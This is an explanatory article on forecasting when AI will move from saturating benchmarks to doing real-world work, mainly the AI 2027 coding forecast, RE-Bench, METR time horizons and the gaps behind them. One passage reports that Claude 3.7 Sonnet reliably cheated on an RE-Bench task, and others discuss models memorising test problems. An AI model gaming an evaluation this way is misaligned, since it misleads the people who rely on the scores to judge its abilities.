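# Forecasting the delay between AI saturating a benchmark and matching humans at real-world work

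## What these forecasts try to predict

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other and with people. AI systems now reach the top of most new benchmarks within months, or within a year or two for the harder ones. At that point they usually still cannot do the job that the benchmark's designers had in mind. Some forecasters have tried to estimate the time between AI topping a benchmark and AI being able to do the corresponding work. The most explicit of these forecasts was published with the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025 and concerned the programming work of an AI company.

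Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks at the research organisation Epoch AI, says he would have overestimated the effects of one such success. The benchmark was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* explains that its creators wanted the questions to be "Google-proof", so they made sure that skilled PhD candidates from other fields could not solve them, even with an incentive to do well. Experts in the right field got about 65% right. In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Adamczewski said that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, he would have predicted much bigger effects on the economy and society than had appeared when AI systems scored, say, 50% on GPQA.

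His colleague Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, did not think that GPQA had misled anyone who interpreted its scores narrowly. Barring outright cheating, such as training on the test, it is safe to infer that a model with a high score will probably solve other self-contained, graduate-level science problems like those in GPQA. The score was never evidence of how much that ability helps a working scientist, or a biologist working outside their field, in chemistry.

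Adamczewski accepted most of this but asked what counts as "similar". People want to generalise beyond the exact tasks in a benchmark, and nobody can say how far they may go. He also suspected that his mistake was part of a pattern in which designers aim a benchmark at some broad ability, AI does very well on it, and the AI is then less useful than its scores suggested. Long pieces of real work may be hard to turn into tasks that anyone can score. Burnham had some evidence on the other side. Coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) have turned out useful on work that does not obviously resemble the benchmark tasks, though he allowed that AI companies may be training them on far more kinds of task than outsiders see. He also noted that investors and customers spent money as if the rising scores meant something large. He thinks they may have been right about the size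 of the effect while others were wrong about its timing.

Burnham's rule is sound as a guide to safe inferences, but it offers little to someone who has to make an unsafe one. Forecasting when AI will do a scientist's job from a test of science questions is, by definition, an unsafe inference. Adamczewski's surprise is harder to interpret because he expected effects on the economy, which depend on how many people use AI as well as on what it can do.

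### The forecast as a sum

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its practical ceiling that it no longer measures progress. That ceiling can be below 100%, because some questions are broken or have a wrong answer in the key. Each forecast sets its own threshold for saturation.

The target milestone is the real-world ability whose arrival is being forecast. The time from saturation until a system exists that can do the real work is the capability gap. In its simplest form the forecast is then:

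date of target = date of saturation + capability gap

Some forecasts have a different kind of target, such as the year in which most hospitals or most law firms use AI for a certain job. These need one more term, the adoption lag, which is the further time until people and organisations use the system for the work:

date of widespread use = date of saturation + capability gap + adoption lag

One way to distinguish the two delays is to imagine that AI research stops tomorrow. A capability gap would never close, however much demand there was, but an adoption lag would keep shrinking as firms found more uses for the systems they had. In the podcast, Burnham considered what would have happened if progress had stopped at GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He thinks that GPT-4 already had a good deal of economic value and that it would have taken a while to work out how to use it everywhere.

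Weak economic effects are therefore poor evidence about either delay on its own. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Slow adoption could explain this, but so could GPT-5.2 being able to do the tasks without being able to do the whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives a reason to suspect the second explanation: the tasks in GDPval and two similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions.

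The saturation date and the delay after it are both uncertain, and forecasters state them as ranges. The delay can matter more than the saturation date. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the AI 2027 work, reports that Eli Lifland and a group from the forecasting company FutureSearch used the same range for the saturation date, but their median dates for reaching the target were 2028 and 2032.

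The gap can also be zero. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved questions that some mathematician wants answered, so solving one is already real work. The gap could be negative if the benchmark demanded more than the job does. Forecasters who speak of a gap assume that their benchmark is easier than their target, and that assumption needs checking each time.

### Time horizon and reliability

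Forecasters need a measure of task difficulty to say how far an AI system is from a target. They most often use the time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The measure comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR hires professionals and times them on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the AI system several times on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success rate to the time the humans took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon in the same way.

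The two can lie far apart. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure in March 2026, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour. The link between them is a slope, β, which expresses how fast success falls off as tasks get longer:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

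With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes, close to the figure for Opus 4.6. A slope of 1 would give three hours. So a claim that AI "can do 12-hour tasks" is incomplete without a success rate.

A forecast's target also depends on reliability, the success rate that the work demands. A programmer who can quickly test whether code works may accept a tool that succeeds half the time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that some tasks, where errors are damaging and hard to spot, are worth automating only at 98% or more. Extrapolating the Opus 4.6 curve with a slope of 0.6 to 98% gives a horizon of about one minute, though this is a calculation rather than a measurement. METR warns that its curve does not fit the top and bottom of the range separately, and that measuring horizons at 99% and above would need a much larger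 and cleaner set of tasks. Still, the calculation shows that how far a model is from a target can depend heavily on the required success rate.

METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every task of about that length. For an employer, this pattern is hardly better than an even chance on every task unless the tasks the model always fails can be recognised in advance.

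A horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI system can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, and an employee who knows the code would need less time for the same job. Horizons also vary by subject. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, such as working through a screen with a mouse, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

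METR's time horizon estimates are uncertain. Its first published figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, excluding publicly available tasks lowers the estimate from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. A forecast that starts from a time horizon, or states its target as one, includes this uncertainty in addition to any uncertainty in the forecaster's judgement about the gap.

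### An invented example: the AI accountant

Accounting has been part of AI testing since 2020. That year saw the release of the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, which, according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, professional accounting among them. Suppose that at the start of Year 1 an AI system passes every accounting exam in the world for the first time. A year later its successor makes no mistakes at all, apart from questions where the answer key is wrong. What happens next is invented too:

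| Target | Arrives at start of | Delay from first pass | Delay from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers nearly any exam-style question correctly | Year 2 | 1 year | none |
| AI can close a firm's monthly accounts, with an accountant checking | Year 4 | 3 years | 2 years |
| AI can close them with nobody checking | Year 7 | 6 years | 5 years |
| Half of all firms let it do so | Year 12 | 11 years | 10 years |

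Every row describes the same AI systems in the same world. A forecaster who answers "no delay" and another who answers "eleven years" could agree about everything that will happen and differ only in which events they choose as the start and end of the delay.

The delay is one year longer in every case if it is measured from when AI passes the exam rather than from when it gets a perfect score. That difference is small here, but it would be large if AI took five years to get the last few percent of the exam right.

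The choice of end point matters far more. An exam question comes with all the information needed to answer it, but someone preparing monthly accounts may find that a client forgot to send some invoices, or that one payment makes sense only to the person who approved it, and there is no answer key to check the result against. METR similarly describes most jobs as involving other people and having no measure of success that a program could score. The second and third rows describe the same task and differ only in the reliability required, which alone adds three years in the example.

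Only the last row contains an adoption lag, the five years from Year 7 to Year 12. An adoption lag always starts when one particular ability arrives. If the target had been for half of all firms to use AI for their accounts *with* an accountant checking, the lag would have begun in Year 4, and firms might have reached that target by Year 6, before the unchecked version existed. A weaker system can be widely used before a stronger one arrives, which is one reason to specify the system and the use in a forecast about "AI doing accounting".

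### Why anyone wants the number

People have little need for a forecast of the gap while a benchmark is unsaturated, because they can watch scores rise with each new model. Once the benchmark saturates, its scores no longer show how much models differ. Epoch AI explains this with an S-shaped curve. Very weak and extremely weak models both score near zero, very good and extremely good models both score near 100%, and the score separates models only in the middle. After saturation, a system that is one improvement away from doing the job can therefore get the same score as one that is ten improvements away. Knowing the difference would help an employer decide whether to train junior staff, and help a researcher judge how soon AI could take over the work of improving AI.

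METR's time horizons have reached the same limit. Its suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR found that the results depend increasingly on choices in the analysis as models come close to completing the suite. Since May 2026, its chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, and many of the projects that interest forecasters take weeks or months.

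The obvious remedy is a harder benchmark. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old approach as using text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take an expert a few hours. It recommends giving up at least one of those features or setting problems beyond what human experts can do. Such benchmarks take more time and money to build, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Adamczewski built MirrorCode, in which an AI system must rewrite an existing program without seeing its source code, as a very hard test, but AI could do many of its early tasks before the benchmark came out.

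AI takes longer to saturate a harder benchmark that more closely resembles the job, which leaves a shorter delay to forecast. The delay disappears only when the benchmark's tasks are themselves work that someone wants done. Burnham argues that even a benchmark that AI saturates on the day of its release is worth having, because it measures progress that people would otherwise only have an impression of. It also gives forecasters a date from which to count the delay, provided they can agree on what score counts as saturation.

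## Setting the starting date: when a benchmark counts as saturated

The AI 2027 forecast counts the delay from the saturation of RE-Bench, a benchmark that METR built to measure how well AI systems do the engineering side of AI research. It has seven tasks, such as fine-tuning the early language model GPT-2 or speeding up a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Each task provides working code, and the aim is to improve its performance as much as possible. One task starts with a script that takes 300 seconds to fine-tune a language model, which a reference solution written by people reduces to 94 seconds.

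METR converts all results to a common scale so that it can average tasks measured in different units, such as seconds and prediction error. The starting code scores 0, the human reference solution scores 1, and anything better than the reference scores above 1. METR also had skilled people attempt the tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic report that the median score for these people was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI system in April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.6.

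### Why 1.5

A benchmark scored like this has no maximum score, so the forecasters had to choose the score that would count as saturation. They first dropped two of the seven tasks. They dropped Scaling Law Experiment because a model can do well on it by luck. The forecast allowed "best-of-K", in which a system attempts a task K times and only its best result counts, so with enough attempts, luck would look like skill. They dropped Restricted MLM Architecture because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it, and METR had not yet found a prompt that made it attempt the task honestly.

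The RE-Bench paper estimates the highest achievable score on each task as a range. The midpoints of those ranges average 1.67 across all seven tasks, though the average may differ for the five that Lifland and Jurkovic used. They chose a threshold of 1.5 to be fairly sure it could be reached. A score of 1.5 beats more than about 95% of the human attempts, and they judged that the best human would average roughly that score in eight hours.

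The rules also limit spending on the AI system's computing power to the wages of a person doing the same task to the same standard. They allow best-of-K because the people doing the tasks could also check their scores while they worked.

### Fitting the curve

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve over time. The usual formula for such a curve, with a lower bound of zero, is the logistic:

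score at time t = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, k is the steepness, and m is the date at which the score is half of L. Setting the score to 1.5 and solving for the date gives:

saturation date = m + (1/k) × ln(1.5 / (L − 1.5))

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the record scores up to early 2025, allowing best-of-K and 16 hours per task. They did not know the ceiling, so they assumed it was normally distributed with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 sometime in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year, which they considered a small change.

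The mean of 2.0 looks high next to the 1.67 used to choose the threshold. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* averages the maximum scores listed for the seven tasks and gets 1.82, although *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* puts the maximum at around 2.0. The choice matters because the logarithm in the formula grows without limit as L falls towards 1.5, and if L is 1.5 or less, the curve never reaches 1.5. Under the assumed distribution, L is 1.5 or less about 2% of the time.

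### What the forecasters actually used

The range of dates on the graph reflects uncertainty about the ceiling and nothing else. For the forecast itself, each forecaster gave an 80% interval, the range that should contain the true date with 80% probability:

| Forecast | When RE-Bench reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve | some time in 2026 |
| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 (80% interval) |
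| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 (80% interval) |
| Metaculus, 13 forecasters | median 31 March 2027; middle half September 2026 to October 2027 |

Lifland's interval is 64 months wide and Jurkovic's is 15, although both had seen the same curve. Both thought the curve was slightly too fast, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. The last row comes from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025), as it stood in August 2025. The question allowed any time budget between 8 and 32 hours. Only thirteen people had forecast, but their median is later than the curve's date and falls outside Jurkovic's interval.

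### Objections to the fit

The most basic objection to the curve is that its data could not locate the ceiling. Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential one:

score ≈ (L × e^(−km)) × e^(kt)

Scores from this stretch can be used to estimate k and the product in the first bracket, but not the ceiling, because a high ceiling with a late midpoint fits them about as well as a low ceiling with an early one. A critic refitted the RE-Bench scores without fixing the ceiling and got a curve that levelled off at about 0.5, which would mean that AI had already stopped improving. The critic didn't believe this result, but used it to argue that the forecasters had determined their answer by assuming a ceiling well above 1.5, and that they hadn't tested this assumption because the other ceilings they tried were also well above 1.5.

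Lifland replied that a ceiling of 0.5 made no sense when the reference solutions score 1.0 and there was reason to think that much better solutions exist, and that an informed guess about the ceiling was better than no fit at all. I think he was right. AI systems have since scored well above 0.5, though this doesn't show that the ceiling is 2.0.

A second complaint was that the simulation behind the final dates never used the fitted curve. It drew its saturation dates from the intervals in the table, but a reader who saw the graph could easily think it used the curve. Lifland accepted that the write-up should have been clearer, but defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgement.

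The hardest objection to answer was that Lifland's interval for when RE-Bench would saturate fit poorly with the time horizons in the same forecast. The forecast put the 80% time horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025, doubling every 4.5 months, and guessed that it would be about 2.5 hours when RE-Bench saturated. That increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 15 months at that rate, which points to the middle of 2026. The middle of Lifland's interval was around the end of 2026, and for the horizon to reach only 2.5 hours by then, its doubling time would have to be over six months. Yet the forecast used a median doubling time of three months for the period straight after saturation, so progress would have to slow down for almost two years and then double in speed as soon as RE-Bench saturated.

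Lifland conceded the inconsistency and agreed that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out of the model. He said it was partly left over from a version the team built before METR published its time horizons. Without RE-Bench, the forecast could start from the current time horizon, which METR measures, and would need no saturation date. That would be an improvement, but the forecast would then depend entirely on time horizons, which have their own problems at long task lengths.

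### Has RE-Bench reached 1.5?

Forecasts of RE-Bench scores one year ahead were fairly accurate. In a survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.1, and the question resolved at 1.13, scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A smaller group of 16 had expected 0.933 in Metaculus' *What will be the best normalized score achieved* (2024). Lifland and Jurkovic also mention a paper that expected a score of 1 only in 2027, which they rightly thought too conservative. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that RE-Bench was the worst question for two of its staff close to AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, because they predicted faster progress than occurred.

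Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a higher score. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 in February 2026 with its Deep Think mode, which spends more computation on each problem, against 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. The 1.04 is lower than the survey's figure for Gemini 3 Pro. The new model cut the fine-tuning script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the time of the human reference solution.

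This falls short of 1.5, and the test differed slightly from the one in the forecast. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also uses five of the seven tasks, but only three of them are in the forecast's set. It leaves out two that need internet access and keeps both that Lifland and Jurkovic dropped. Each task gets 16 attempts of two hours, or 32 hours in total, whereas the fitted curve assumed 16 hours.

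Google DeepMind does not give the cost of these runs, so outsiders cannot check them against the human-cost rule. The rule may allow more spending than it seems to, because it includes the extra cost of getting people to succeed when they fail at first, and hardly anyone reaches 1.5. If one eight-hour attempt in twenty did, the rule would allow about 160 hours of wages. However, according to the model card, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode in cybersecurity tests once inference costs were included.

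Other companies' models may be further ahead. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* compiles results from METR's runs on all seven tasks, counting each run as a success or a failure. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 97% of its runs and Gemini 3 Pro in 35%. A run succeeds if it roughly matches the average human score, so runs scoring 0.7 and 1.5 can count the same, and the success rates can't be converted into a normalised score. But they suggest that Google's figures understate what the best system could do in early 2026.

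No published result settles whether any system has reached 1.5 under the original rules. A rough calculation shows when one might have. Suppose the record was 0.6 in February 2025 and 1.27 in February 2026, and ignore the differences between the two tests. A logistic curve through both points reaches 1.5 on a date that depends on the ceiling:

| Assumed ceiling | Curve reaches 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | June 2026 |
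| 2.0 | July 2026 |
| 1.82 | August 2026 |
| 1.67 | September 2026 |
| 1.55 | February 2027 |
| 1.5 or below | never |

Two points are far too few for a forecast. But at a score of 1.27, the choice among the published ceilings changes the date by only a couple of months. That choice mattered much more in April 2025, when the record was 0.6. The forecast of 2026 may well be right about the score but still be impossible to confirm, because nobody has published the costs.

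### False ceilings

RE-Bench has no answer key. When a benchmark does have one, any errors in the key lower the highest score a system can reach without cheating. A forecaster who doesn't know by how much may wait for a score above that limit.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which an AI system must fix a reported bug in a real software project, and automatic tests check the fix. Human annotators had screened the problems to remove faulty ones. In the survey for the end of 2025, the median forecast was 88%, and some respondents reasoned that scores would climb quickly to a saturation point of around 90%. The best score was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5 to 10%.

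An audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 suggests a higher rate. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If every correct solution to those problems failed and all the other problems were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A forecaster who set the saturation threshold at 90% would conclude that AI had not saturated the benchmark, however good it had become.

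A system can score above such a ceiling. A flawed test may accept one correct solution and reject another, so a system can pass by happening to write the version the test expects. 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models that Epoch had run. A system can also pass by remembering the expected version, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

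### Scores that arrive too early

Training on test questions, which researchers call contamination, brings the saturation date forward because it raises the score without an equal gain in the ability to solve new problems. On a benchmark with faulty tests, a system that relies on memory can even score higher than a perfect programmer would. One remedy is to keep the questions hidden from the developer. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a trial in which outside organisations test one of its smaller models on confidential questions. The trial uses cryptography to prevent the questions from being used to improve later models.

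Best-of-K has a similar effect on the date without any cheating. If a system has a 10% chance of producing an excellent solution, 16 independent attempts give it an 81% chance of producing at least one. A scoring program then picks the best attempt. Jurkovic estimated that best-of-K was worth four to eight months of progress on RE-Bench.

Whether best-of-K is a fair measure depends on the job. An engineer who wants a faster script can run 16 candidates and time them, just as the benchmark does. But no program can pick out the best design for a system that other people will use, so the engineer has to read all 16. Best-of-K therefore gives the right date for the benchmark as defined, but the forecaster must then lengthen the gap that follows by the number of months best-of-K moved that date earlier, at least for work that nobody can score automatically.

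### How an error carries into the final forecast

In the simple sum from the previous section, a saturation date that is six months too early makes the final date six months too early. Uncertainty about the saturation date carries over too. Lifland's final range could hardly be narrower than his 64-month range for saturation, unless late saturation tended to go with a short gap.

The less obvious errors come from what the forecaster assumes AI can do on the starting date. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that systems would sometimes do hours-long tasks with little help but would need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. They measured the remaining gap from an 80% time horizon of about 2.5 hours. Suppose instead that a system reaches a score of 1.5 by using best-of-K while its 80% horizon is only one hour. The gap is then 1.3 doublings longer, which adds about four months at their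 median doubling time. A forecaster who moves the starting date to when the system reached that score, but doesn't lengthen the gap, will predict the superhuman coder about four months too early.

A false ceiling causes the opposite mistake. If faulty tests hold scores down for a year after AI has mastered the sound problems, a forecaster who waits for the official threshold starts counting a year late. By then, another year of improvement may already have closed part of the gap.

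## Listing and sizing the gaps between the benchmark and the job

Once an AI system has saturated RE-Bench, the AI 2027 forecast needs an account of what that system still cannot do. A solution to an RE-Bench task typically changes about 250 lines of code, in files that total about 500. A newcomer needs little background to attempt it, and a program will score the work at any moment. The target, a superhuman coder, is AI that does an AI company's coding as well as its best engineer, 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies as there are engineers. Lifland and Jurkovic took four differences between the two from the RE-Bench paper, then added specialisation, and cost and speed. A final item stands for anything they had missed. Each gap ends when AI reaches a milestone:

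1. Time horizon: AI can do a wide variety of AI research software projects that take a person about a month, changing up to 10,000 lines of code in files totalling up to 20,000. It has clear instructions and tests to check its work against. It succeeds 80% of the time, at the same cost and speed as a person.
2. Engineering complexity: it can also do projects that change more than 20,000 lines in files totalling more than 500,000.
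3. Feedback loops: it can do all this with no tests provided and only a vague description of what the project should deliver.
4. Parallel projects: it can work on several projects whose code has to fit together, such as one system for training models, one for running experiments and one for analysing the data.
5. Specialisation: it can do the exact projects that AI companies work on.
6. Cost and speed: a company can run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast.
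7. Other gaps: the superhuman coder exists.

### Why each milestone includes the ones before it

Each milestone after the first requires everything the earlier ones did, plus something more. A system that reaches one milestone has therefore reached all the earlier ones, so no gap can be less than zero and the forecasters can add the gaps up. If the second milestone were only the ability to edit very large codebases, this could fail. AI might learn to make small edits to a huge codebase long before it could do a month-long project of any kind. The time from the first milestone to the second would then be negative, and adding it to the other gaps would make no sense.

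The time horizon is the only property that keeps growing after its own milestone is reached. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that it rises from about a month to about six months as projects become larger and vaguer, because such projects take people longer.

Under this rule, the size of a gap depends on its place in the list, because it measures only what an AI system still has to gain once it has every ability listed earlier. The gap can be very small even for a difficult skill. Coordinating several codebases is hard for people, but the forecasters gave it only a month or two because they thought a system at the third milestone would already have most of the necessary skills.

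The table gives each forecaster's median and 80% interval, in months of progress at the 2024 rate. The FutureSearch column combines the views of two professional forecasters.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | What the size rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) | METR's trend, with judged start and end points |
| Engineering complexity | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) | METR's trend, then halved by judgement |
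| Feedback loops | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) | A little data, mostly intuition |
| Parallel projects | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) | Intuition |
| Specialisation | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) | Intuition |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) | Data on falling prices |
| Other | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) | Intuition |

FutureSearch gives the smallest estimate for the time-horizon gap and the largest for every other gap, so it disagrees with Lifland and Jurkovic about the difficulties that time horizons leave out. The medians for the six gaps after time horizon add up to about 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for FutureSearch, though adding medians is only a rough guide.

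For each of those six gaps, Lifland and Jurkovic chose an interval, which determined the median. The model uses a lognormal distribution, whose median is the geometric mean of the two ends, so an interval of 0.5 to 18 months gives √(0.5 × 18) = 3 months. FutureSearch's medians do not fit this rule. Its interval for feedback loops would give a median of about 10 months, but FutureSearch estimated 18.3. If the simulation treated FutureSearch's intervals like the others, as the write-up implies, its median gaps were smaller than FutureSearch's.

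### The time-horizon gap by hand

The first gap is the easiest to check, because it follows from three inputs. Lifland gave each as an 80% interval:

| Input | Interval | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon when RE-Bench saturates | 0.5 to 15 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 80% time horizon needed for the milestone | 8 to 1,000 hours | 89 hours |
| Doubling time | 0.5 to 18 months | 3 months |

Getting from 2.7 hours to 89 takes log₂(89 / 2.7) ≈ 5 doublings. At three months each, that is 15 months.

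To estimate the starting horizon, Lifland first guessed that a system scoring 1.5 on RE-Bench would succeed on about 60% of eight-hour tasks. METR had found that requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortens the horizon about fivefold, so he guessed that going from 60% to 80% would shorten it about 3.5 times, to a little over two hours. He rounded this to 2.5 hours. He and Jurkovic based the needed horizon on their judgement of how long projects at the easier end of difficult coding work take.

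The simulation gives a median of 18 months, three more than the hand calculation, and the write-up does not explain why. The simulation draws each input from its whole range instead of using the medians, and it lets the doubling time change. In 45% of Lifland's runs each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in 10% of runs it takes 10% more. Neither difference explains the extra months. Five doublings take about 12 months if they speed up and 18 if they slow down, and speeding up is much more likely. Drawing the three inputs independently, with a steady doubling time, gives a median of only about a year. It is also unclear why Jurkovic's inputs give slightly more than Lifland's by hand (15.6 months) but less in the simulation (16).

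The length of the target may partly explain this. The milestone describes projects of about a month, or 160 working hours, while the interval for the needed horizon has a median of 89 hours. Reaching 160 hours would take almost six doublings, or about 18 months. Chance may also contribute, since Lifland cautioned in a later update that effects on the median, each taken from 5,000 simulated runs, were imprecise by a month or two.

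Three months is small compared with an interval of 2 to 144 months. If all three inputs were at their unfavourable ends, AI would need 11 doublings of 18 months each, which would take over 16 years. If all three were at their favourable ends, the system would have a 15-hour horizon at saturation and need only an 8-hour one, so there would be no gap.

The median depends most on the doubling time. Lifland and Jurkovic put it at 4.5 months in early 2025, which would make the gap about 23 months. They shortened it to three months partly because they thought doublings would probably have sped up by the time RE-Bench saturated. They also thought that by the time the trend on METR's tasks reached the needed horizon, AI would have passed the milestone in other respects, such as coping with poor feedback. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal objected that the simulation also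 uses the shorter time in runs that assume a constant doubling time, so those runs include an acceleration they should exclude.

Measuring the gap in doublings also assumes that how long a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 software tasks, supports this overall but finds an irregularity between 2 and 30 minutes. The gap lies well above that range, but a horizon of 89 hours is well beyond METR's longest task, which takes people about 30 hours, so the last part of the gap is pure extrapolation.

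### Larger codebases

Lifland sized the engineering-complexity gap as if it were another time horizon. The second milestone doubles the lines changed and multiplies the total lines in the files by 25. He thought the lines changed mattered more, so he treated the two together as a fourfold increase, or two doublings. On METR's tasks, the amount of code grows in proportion to the time horizon, so he allowed three months per doubling, or six months in total. He then halved this to three months, because the amount of code AI can handle should grow faster when nothing else about the task gets harder. He divided and multiplied that estimate by six to get an interval of half a month to 18 months. Jurkovic adopted the same reasoning and numbers.

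titotal pointed out that three months was already the doubling time at saturation, and that in runs where doublings speed up it should be much shorter by the second milestone. titotal counted eight further doublings, which would bring it down to 1.2 months. On Lifland's medians there are only five, which would bring it down to about 1.8. The objection is correct for those runs, but fixing it would shorten a three-month gap by only a month or so.

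Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch raises a more important objection, because he rejects the whole extrapolation. He argues that changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 is a different kind of task from the smaller changes in the data. AI companies might need to train for it in a new way, on artificial examples of good large changes, and he expects that producing those examples would cause a significant delay. FutureSearch also doubted that building a large new project is a good guide to finding and fixing faults in an existing one. Its 11-month estimate may be too low by its own reasoning, because its notes are about a codebase of 100,000 lines, a fifth of the size in the published milestone.

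### Working without feedback

The largest disagreement concerns the third milestone. The AI systems that do well on RE-Bench rely heavily on its scoring program. FutureSearch notes that they used it 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. It also notes that much of their performance came from adjusting initial settings until the score improved. AI systems writing software from a vague description would have no such score.

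Lifland's estimate has three steps:

- Taking away best-of-K and other feedback during the task would set AI back by 1 to 18 months.
- This covers only 5% to 50% of the distance to work that is very hard to evaluate, so the full distance is 2 to 20 times as large.
- A system that has reached the second milestone will already have covered 50% to 90% of that distance, which leaves 10% to 50%.

Multiplying the geometric means of the three ranges gives the median:

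4.2 months × 6.3 × 0.22 ≈ 6 months

The write-up gives the second step's multiplier as 2 to 10. The 10 looks like a slip for 20, because 5% of the distance implies a factor of 20, and treating the three ranges as independent lognormals gives exactly the published interval of 0.8 to 45 months only if the multiplier goes up to 20. Lifland had asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, and the result seemed about right to him. Only the first step's setback could be measured on existing benchmarks.

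Jurkovic made a similar calculation with narrower ranges. He attributed 4 to 8 months to best-of-K and thought this was about a third of the total difficulty, which implies a total of 12 to 24 months. He expected systems that could handle very long tasks and very large codebases to have already closed half of that gap, leaving 6 to 12 months. His published median is lower, at 3 months, and he called it mostly an intuitive guess.

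#### Messiness and the time-shift method

Jurkovic also used a method that relies much more on data. It uses messiness, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists 16 features that make real work harder than most benchmark tasks. These include having no way to check an answer along the way, mistakes that can't be undone, surroundings that change while the AI works, and scoring rules that the instructions leave partly unstated. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has, from 0 to 16.

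METR's own tasks are fairly tidy. They average 3.2 points for messiness and none scores above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of a given length, each extra point lowered AI success rates by about 8 percentage points.

The obvious way to use such data is to compare success rates on messier and less messy tasks at the same date. That gives a difference in percentage points, but a forecaster needs months. Jurkovic therefore took the best success rate that any model had reached on the messier tasks and looked up when a model had first passed that rate on the less messy ones:

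| Length of task | Best rate on messier tasks | When AI passed that rate on less messy tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | about 60% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | November 2023 (a version of GPT-4) | 15 months |
| Over an hour | about 10% (o1, December 2024) | May 2024 (GPT-4o) | 7 months |

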